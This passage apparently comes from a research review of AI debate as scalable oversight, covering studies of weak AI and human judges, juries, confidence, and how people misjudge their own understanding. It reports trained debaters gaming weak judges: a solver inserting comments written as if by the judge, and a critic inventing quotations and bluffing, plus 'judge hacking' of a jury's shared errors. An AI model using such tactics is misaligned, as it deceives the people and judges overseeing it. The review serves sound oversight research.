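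The models were bad at lying and gave themselves away in ways that a more capable liar would not. One consultant claimed that a function that counts sentences starting with "I" would count one in "Hello world", and defended this by appealing to the function's "metaphorical" logic. A debater in the first pilot admitted that its answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if its instructions hinted at misleading the judge, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides.

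Ten debates are also too few to estimate accuracy precisely. If the verdicts were independent, eight right out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

The judges' behaviour is more informative than their scores. One judge reported working through the computation step by step and reaching one of the two answers. This is possible for f(8) because, once someone has explained the rule, the judge needs only addition to produce the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24. But the judges hardly used their search engine, and several times they searched for the name of a variable. Programmers make these names up, so a search can't explain them. A judge who can't tell an invented name from a word of the programming language doesn't know what to look up. The team also worried that a dishonest debater could invent a consistent set of false rules for the language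 that only an outside source would expose.

### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on judges who see the whole problem. A stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. Both then make further statements, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. They compare this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Because the critic may agree, it is more like a reviewer than a committed opponent, and one reader objected that this isn't really debate.

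They used 976 programming problems, with hidden tests that decide whether a program is right, and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. In each puzzle, the solver uses a few examples to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid.

They scored the judges with macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting everything. It starts with two quantities for the right solutions. Precision is the share of the judge's "right" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. They combine as follows:

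F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for the wrong solutions gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts all 100 is 70% accurate, but has an F1 of 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so the macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge who correctly accepts 60 and correctly rejects 20 is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

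| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 |

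The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two changes are not, although the experiment could have missed a real gain of three to five points.

Debate helped mainly by making judges accept fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted a solution in 18.3% of verdicts with a consultant and 8.3% with a debate. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake. On code, adding a second consultant made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse, so the critic's benefit came from more than the extra text.

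The size of the gain depends on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge did better under consultancy. The original instructions told the judge to be sceptical and look for a counterexample. In one case, it reported a bug that a line of the program already prevented, and overruled a proposer and a critic who were both right.

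A reader also objected that debate could score higher on macro-F1 just because judges accept fewer solutions after a debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) replied in the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate still raised ordinary accuracy by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus.

A faulty answer key can distort results more than the choice of score does. In an earlier experiment with a different set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the programs labelled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the tasks and their tests, and found problems in 646 of 1,140 tasks. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and last day. There are ten such dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test counted only nine as correct. Both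 debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

To test the first condition, they compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. The critic scored clearly higher than the judge in the three pairs where debate helped, slightly lower in the gpt-oss pair, and only 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pair. In all five pairs, including the two that gained nothing from debate, the debater was better at checking solutions than at finding them, so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

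For the second condition, they checked correct verdicts for work the judge had done itself, such as tracing the program or constructing a counterexample. The table shows how often the judge did such work.

| Judge | Sees only the solution | Consultancy | Solution and critic's first statement | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
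| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate often checked solutions when there was no critic. Once a critic had spoken, they mostly summarised what the two sides had said. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate of checking fell from 82% to 31%. An AI model, Claude Opus, decided what counted as checking, and no person had tested its labels for reliability, but small labelling errors could not explain so large a fall.

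Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell which one mattered. A judge might have good reason not to check a critic that is no better than itself.

High rates of checking also don't mean that a judge can resist a bad critic. In their later post, Elasky and colleagues split each judge's recall by whether the critic was right. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The critic probably makes mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. The judge may also share the critic's blind spots, since both come from the same family of models. Even so, the researchers suspect that the judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, which is consistent with the judge copying the critic.

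### A counterexample that the judge checked

One programming problem shows more clearly what checking requires. It involves trees, meaning diagrams of points branching out from a single root. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points in the branch that starts there, including the point itself. Given numbers n and s, the program must draw a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that this is impossible.

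The proposer's program reported that the task was impossible when s was less than n or above a maximum. The lower limit was wrong. The root's subtree contains all n points, and each of the other n − 1 points has a subtree of at least one, so the sum is at least:

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

For three points, the smallest possible sum is 5, but the program also accepted 3 and 4.

Without a critic, the judge traced the problem's examples and one simple case, none of which could have exposed the mistake, and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge read that the smallest sum occurs when every other point attaches directly to the root. It recalculated the limit, then tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program produced a tree with subtree sizes of 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, not the required 3. The judge rejected the program, which had failed six of its ten hidden tests.

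An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* observes that the judge didn't have to become an expert in competitive programming to do this. The critic had found a mistake in the part of the program that was easy to check. A layperson could probably follow the objection with a drawing of three points and an explanation of what a subtree is, but would need much more to follow the rest of the program, which searches for a suitable tree.

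### A counterexample that the judge ignored

In a problem about the smallest number of points to block on a grid, the correct answer for n = 0 is 1. The proposer's program sets m to 1, doubles m while it is smaller than n, then prints 4 × m. When n is 0, m is already larger than n, so it stays at 1 and the program prints 4.

The critic correctly identified that the program fails for n = 0, but gave its output as 0 when it was actually 4. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1, although the program had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

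The judge failed even though it almost certainly had the knowledge to get this right. It can solve 59% of such problems by itself, and this check requires reading only a few short lines. An opponent had found the mistake, reduced the dispute to a single number and told the judge where to look, which is nearly all that debaters need to do according to the theory of debate.

### What this means for the threshold and for structure

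Elasky and colleagues describe their results as evidence that debate helps once a judge is above a certain level of capability. Gemma 7B's failure to benefit in the 2024 experiments also fits a threshold. But the threshold can't simply be how many problems the judge can solve alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles alone and gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but a judge that can't find the rule behind a puzzle may still be able to test one that someone else proposes.

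The same judge may also benefit from an opponent on one task and not on another. When Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 as judge was 0.682 with a consultant, 0.746 with a debate and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The opponent seems to have undone the harm from the consultant's one-sided argument without helping the judge do better than it did with the solution alone.

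None of these experiments varied the judge's knowledge separately from its other abilities, so they support Irving and Askell's threshold of ability more directly than a threshold of knowledge such as the one in the ecology study. To check a claim, a judge needs some knowledge of the subject and also has to decide to use it.

The best evidence that debate's structure can make up for a judge's lack of ability comes from Elasky and colleagues, who took the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair and had the stronger model judge them instead of the weaker one. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. Adding a critic had therefore brought the weaker judge nearly to the stronger one's level, at least for a judge that could already read programs.

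The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit. When the researchers removed the later rounds, judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found that three rounds were no better than one. So the experiments support giving the judge one good objection, but they hardly test the more ambitious idea in the complexity argument, that a long chain of claims over many rounds of debate can reduce a hard question to an easy one.

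An objection is also less useful if the judge can't tell whether it is real or invented. In the puzzles, critics objected to correct solutions in less than 2% of cases. In programming, they did so in 3% to 11%, often because they had traced the program incorrectly. Elasky and colleagues think a false trace is easier to make plausible because the judge isn't running the program, whereas anyone can check a false rule against the example grids. In the surgical case, a lay judge could check a critic's claim about the hospital file against the file, but couldn't check a claim about what the surgeon should have seen.

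### Training against a weak judge

The AI debaters in the experiments so far were not trained on these judges' verdicts. With such training, debaters can learn what a particular judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this by training one Gemini model as both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters.) The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

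Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language and inserted comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Accuracy reached 74.7% with a critic and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic's two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more because developers without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and so when to stop training.

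Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then weakened the judge further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With only a critic, this judge became much less reliable. When the solver could also answer the critic, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic. The solver's answer may have mattered here because the critic had learned to bluff. The critic made up quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem and put its claims in capital letters. A judge that saw no answer to these tactics was easily swayed.

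Without a length limit, the critic could manipulate even the normal judge. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem. The researchers stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, but admit that these also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. This especially hurts a judge with a knowledge gap, who needs a longer explanation than an expert does.

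Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Debate can therefore improve the solutions while making the judge's verdicts less reliable. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants a better solver, but it doesn't help someone who must decide whether to believe a particular answer.

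### From AI judges to people

Khan and colleagues tested people and AI judges in similar conditions. AI judges were 22 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, while people were only 10 points more accurate, mainly because people did much better than AI judges with a consultant (78% against 54%). Experiments with AI judges may therefore overstate how much people need an opponent. They may also understate what people can learn from one, since Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgments but not those of weaker AI models.

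A weak AI judge also differs from a layperson in what it lacks. Qwen3.5-35B can solve 65% of the programming problems it judges, so it already knows what a loop is and how to trace one. It resembles a less skilled programmer more than someone who has never seen a program. The weakened judge in the training experiment is like an expert in a hurry. Most of these experiments therefore test judges who reason less well or make less effort, and provide very little evidence about judges who lack the necessary concepts.

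People seem to vary in whether they check or defer. In the first New York University pilot, one judge traced the function by hand. In the second, another judge who was not very confident believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. The consultant's answer was right, but a well-prepared dishonest consultant could have been just as consistent.

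## Are mistaken beliefs worse than ignorance?

Suppose two laypeople judge the surgical debate. One has no idea who is right, and the other is sure that a patient who signed a consent form can't claim negligence. Both might get the same low score on a test of prior knowledge, so studies like the Simonsmeier meta-analysis can't show which of them is easier to help. The second judge has to give up a belief first, like the people in Brod's example who think whales are fish, and until then may dismiss everything a debater says about the missing X-ray.

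Education researchers call such beliefs misconceptions. One way to correct them is a refutation text, which describes the mistaken idea and explains why it is wrong. A very short one for this judge could say that many people think a signed form prevents a patient from suing, but the patient has accepted only the risks of careful surgery. The 2008 experiment on impasses supports this approach. But a debater can use it only by knowing or guessing what the judge believes.

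### Mainstream and sceptical judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 judges who held mainstream views on COVID-19 with 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. GPT-4o acted as the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and assessed the claim before and after each one.

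| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges but by only 4.7 for sceptics, a difference that was not statistically significant. Debate improved both groups by about seven points, so the smaller margin for sceptics does not mean that they are harder to help. The margins differ because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better.

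Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant too much. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. The sceptics' distrust may have protected them, although these figures come from only 140 sessions and each person judged several claims.

The study is a weak test of misconceptions because the sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges to begin with. Someone can distrust official advice on COVID-19 and still be right about cloth masks. Comparing judges by their confidence in a wrong answer is more informative. After a debate, judges who had been wrong with low confidence changed to the right answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for those with moderate confidence and 33.3% for those with high confidence. This fits the idea that hesitant judges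 are easier to correct than convinced ones, though the convinced judges may also have been wrong about harder claims.

### Ten unfamiliar topics

Most people had heard a lot about COVID-19 by the time of that experiment. Carro and colleagues instead chose topics on which people would have weaker beliefs, so that about half would start out with the wrong belief. They analysed verdicts from 507 people across five experiments.

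Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that someone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound, or that no one had. The participant then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements without knowing what the participant believed, and the participant chose again.

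In this debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began carrying passengers in 1976. The other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who believes that Concorde flew can reject this reply without learning any new concept. Many of the questions also depend on whether something happened, so they are closer to an information gap than the bile duct dispute is. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

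Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen changed to the right answer and 18 changed to the wrong one.

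The debate clearly improved people's answers, but it didn't make them reliable. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 verdicts would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

The results for people with correct and mistaken general beliefs bear most directly on whether mistaken beliefs are worse than ignorance.

| General belief before the debate | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong at first, then corrected |
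|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 of 18 |
| Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 of 36 |

People with a mistaken general belief gained 24 points and the others gained 9, although neither gain was statistically significant by itself. The first group gained more mainly because more of them started out wrong. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in each group. The 18 people who were wrong despite a correct general belief resemble ignorant judges, since they lacked a detail but had no broader misconception to overcome. So a misconception doesn't seem to have made a wrong answer harder to correct, but with only 18 people like this, their true correction rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 59%.

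Even so, people with a mistaken belief were right less than half the time after the debate, slightly worse than a judge who knew nothing and guessed would have done.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects a judge's general belief or only the answer to the question debated. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before reading the debate. The 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether a judge who learns the truth about Concorde's ban would also reject other false claims about supersonic flight.

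### What confidence is worth

A protocol could ask judges how confident they are and discard low-confidence verdicts. Carro and colleagues tried this with people who had read a debate, some of whom then discussed it with others. Accuracy was 61.3% across all verdicts and 74.0% across those given with at least 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 85% left only 27.6% of the verdicts and an accuracy of 75.0%, so a quarter of these confident verdicts were still wrong.

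This might be a worthwhile trade-off when a developer can collect many verdicts and needs only some of them for training. It helps much less when someone has to decide one particular case. It could also bias training towards questions that judges feel sure about.

Judges' confidence is a less useful guide to their accuracy after a consultancy than after a debate. Among people who questioned a consultant, average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, even though their accuracy did not improve. After a debate, it rose from 58% to 68%. Rahman and colleagues found a similar problem using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after a consultancy they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

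In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who were less confident before the debate improved by about four points more than confident people. This agrees with the results on COVID-19, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### A belief that the protocol creates

A judge with no opinion about surgery may form one after seeing the AI system's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this using questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions. The freelancers gave a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and Recchia and colleagues told the freelancers that it was right most of the time but not always.

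Half the freelancers also received a list of research suggestions, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list made no significant difference overall. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, and neither group did better than GPT-4 alone. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

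The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. A judge who weighed the evidence correctly would not do this. Suppose the judge begins 75% sure of an answer, and research would uncover a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and no right ones. If the judge finds no contradiction, the answer is now about 83% likely to be right:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 0.83

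If the judge finds a contradiction, their confidence in the answer falls to zero. Averaged over all the wrong answers, it would fall from 75% to 50%. The freelancers' confidence rose, so they must have overlooked contradictions or given too much weight to not finding any.

Their comments support this. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the same work, one participant concluded that GPT-4 must be right because nothing online specifically disputed its answer. Another struggled with a legal question and leaned towards GPT-4's answer because GPT-4 was usually right. Both answers were wrong. Similarly, a layperson in the surgical case could look up bile duct injuries, confirm that they are a recognised complication, and feel surer that the surgeon was not negligent.

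Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Showing people the answer seems to have pulled their scores towards GPT-4's accuracy, which helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest. Ten people are too few to be sure of this.

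An opposing argument may protect judges from trusting the AI system too much. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each and let them chat with GPT-3.5, whose own first answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also read an argument for each side. Those who only chatted were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. When the model's first answer was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had only chatted. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be confirmed in another experiment.

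In 72 conversations, the participant was right even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together useful information from different questions. In 20, the model supported the right answer during the chat. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work well against a model that lies consistently or is consistently mistaken.

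### When judges know something the model doesn't

These results are less encouraging than the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a model scored higher than either the model or the people did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts to find out why. On the exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

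This would make sense if people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. They might then beat the model without detecting any of its mistakes. The transcripts don't prove that they did this, because people may also have sent more messages about harder questions.

Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of them, whether or not the person knows the answer. A person who follows this strategy is right on:

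k + (1 − k) × m

This is k × (1 − m) more than the model alone. If the person knows 40% of the answers and the model gets 60% right, together they get 76%, a gain of 16 percentage points. If a better model gets 95% right, the gain shrinks to two points. It disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer, even if the model still makes mistakes on other questions, because the person would accept all of those mistakes.

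On the story questions, the number of messages made no clear difference. People had five minutes for a long story they had never read, so they rarely had an answer of their own. The gain on these questions must have come from something else, perhaps checking parts of the text. The reanalysis therefore does more to weaken the evidence that ordinary chat helps with a knowledge gap than the evidence that it helps with an information gap.

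It also complicates the advice to recruit judges with more prior knowledge. Knowledge that lets a judge answer the question directly becomes less useful as models improve, while knowledge that helps the judge recognise a bad argument may remain useful for longer. An experiment that measures only final accuracy can't distinguish the effects of these two kinds of knowledge.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

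Finding people with particular beliefs is slow. Rahman and colleagues considered 650 candidates to find their 68 judges, so they also tested AI judges with personas, which are instructions to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

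Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. Most of the larger models already knew the topics well, so they had few mistakes for debate to correct. GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85.3% to 78.9% was not significant, nor were the changes in three other large models. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

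The researchers then instructed AI judges to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro still improved significantly after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to become more committed to whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a mistaken belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a correct one. Neither change was statistically significant, but similar and larger changes were significant when the judge answered a different question on the same topic.

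An AI judge told to answer as if it held a mistaken belief is a poor substitute for a person who holds one. Claude probably had the correct information and was following an instruction to answer from a certain point of view. It was also told to change its mind if the debate gave good enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues admit that the two instructions may have been hard for judges to reconcile. The people with mistaken beliefs were not playing a role, and 13 of them changed to the right answer while only two changed to the wrong one.

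### Voting and discussion

If judges hold different beliefs, combining their verdicts may cancel some of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote as its verdict. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant, but weighting produced only two more correct final verdicts out of 72 than a simple majority did. The researchers formed the groups after collecting the data, so participants didn't know they were part of a jury.

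Voting worked far better when most of the group held the correct general belief. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 83.3% in those groups and from 19.4% to 41.7% in groups with a mistaken majority, though neither increase was statistically significant by itself. The pattern fits the 50% threshold in Condorcet's theorem.

Other participants answered after reading the debate, then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading, but this gain was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Discussion left accuracy almost unchanged at 62.2% but raised average confidence from 66% to 71%. When people discussed the debate with two AI models arguing for opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was also not significant.

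AI judges in a discussion were more likely to change their answers when they were outnumbered. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, while judges in the majority changed theirs 8% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree raised the rate for lone judges to 54% and significantly lowered the panel's accuracy. Some of the judges who gave in had been right. Lone judges assigned the correct belief abandoned the right answer 26% of the time, while those assigned the mistaken belief switched to the right answer 18% of the time.

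Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion significantly raised their accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical models fell slightly but not significantly. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its final accuracy.

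### Juries against judge hacking

The case for a jury is stronger when debaters actively look for a judge's weaknesses. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call this "judge hacking" in a 2026 paper, which Carro and colleagues summarise. Voudouris and his co-authors argue that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. Irving's protocol addresses the same risk by letting the debater who attacks a claim replace a small share of the judge's answers.

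Suppose each of three jurors is wrong about 1% of the claims a debater could raise. A debater facing a single juror needs to find one of those claims. To win a majority vote, the debater needs a claim that at least two jurors get wrong. If the jurors' misconceptions are unrelated, only about one claim in 3,400 meets that condition. If all three share the same misconceptions, one in 100 does, and the jury gives no more protection than a single juror.

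*SLMJury* (2026) shows how little a jury may add when its members make the same mistakes. The study tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time. If K judges each have an error rate of ε, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the variance in the share of judges who are wrong is:

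ε × (1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1) × ρ] / K

When judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging three judges reduces the variance to a third of a single judge's. When ρ is 0.8, averaging three judges reduces the variance by only 13%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 20%.

AI judges also tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that this accounted for at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of judge, task and protocol. A jury of such judges would probably accept many of the same wrong solutions.

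A developer can't just recruit people who hold the correct belief, because on the questions that need scalable oversight, it's possible that nobody knows which belief is correct. Choosing jurors whose likely mistakes differ may be more practical. For the surgical case, a jury could include one person who thinks a consent form prevents a claim, another who thinks every surgical injury is somebody's fault, and a third who believes neither. Each misconception would then be in the minority. A short list of true-or-false statements could identify these beliefs before the debate, though someone would have to think of the right statements and keep the jurors' answers from the debaters.

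The jurors should also give their verdicts before talking to each other, and without knowing which answer is the AI system's. Otherwise the system's answer could give them all the same mistaken belief, as it may have done to the freelancers who researched surgery and law.

Nobody has yet shown that a mixed jury can withstand debaters who learn its weaknesses. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments had to defend fixed statements and could not steer the argument towards whatever the judges misunderstood. Training debaters against a mixed jury would be a better test, because the debaters would have a reason to look for misconceptions that most of the jury shares.

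## Can novices tell when they have understood an argument?

If novice judges could tell when an argument was beyond them, they could abstain and give verdicts only on arguments they understood. In the surgical case, a lay judge who couldn't follow A's reply about the X-ray could say so, and someone could explain it again or pass the case to a surgeon. But judges' confidence is at best a rough guide to whether they have understood, since a quarter of the most confident verdicts in Carro and colleagues' experiments were wrong.

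### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they wrote the explanations.

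People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A judge may therefore notice an unfamiliar word more easily than a gap in a chain of causes. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. Similarly, a lay judge who knows that an X-ray shows the ducts may feel they know enough. But they may not know that the surgeon has to cut a duct before taking the X-ray, and B's argument depends on this.

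A protocol could ask judges to explain an argument before ruling on it. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested how trying to explain something affects people's view of their own knowledge. In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had tried to explain and for the other five. People tend to give lower ratings the second time anyway, so the next two experiments included a group that copied out a text instead. Explaining still lowered people's ratings, even for unrelated things; for example, people who had tried to explain a zipper said they knew less about how snow forms.

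A drop in a judge's ratings doesn't show which argument the judge failed to understand. A judge who can't explain an X-ray might also start to doubt a legal rule they had understood correctly. The judge's explanation is more informative because a missing step shows where the judge is lost, but someone who understands the argument has to read it.

Feeling ignorant might still help if it made people listen to better sources. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, asked people whether they agreed with claims, such as the claim that trade with China makes most Americans better off, and then showed them the views of either 100 economists or 100 members of the public. In the first study, people moved about as far towards the public as towards the economists. In the second, 399 people first tried to explain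 how trade with China affects the American economy. They then moved 0.33 points towards the economists and 0.11 towards the public on a five-point scale. Later studies found a similar pattern when people had explained recycling or how a helicopter flies.

Only the fifth study randomly assigned some people to copy out a text instead of explaining anything, and in that study explaining made no significant difference. Meyers and colleagues found an effect when they pooled all five studies, but that comparison mixes people recruited for different experiments. Even a real effect would not help a debate judge much. People who feel ignorant can defer to economists over the public because they know which group is better informed, but a judge can't choose between debaters this way because both know more than the judge.

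### When an easy text feels like an easy subject

A debater can make a judge feel less ignorant just by writing clearly. In two experiments, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (*The seduction of easiness*, 2012) found that scientific arguments that were easy to understand persuaded laypeople more than difficult ones. After reading the easy arguments, people were also more confident in their own evaluation and less inclined to consult an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect.

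The effect also occurs with real journalism. Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, describes a study in which Scharrer's team gave 73 German adults four questions from an imaginary friend, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each question came with an article about relevant research. Two articles came from publications for medical professionals and two from the popular press. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims, felt more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed an expert.

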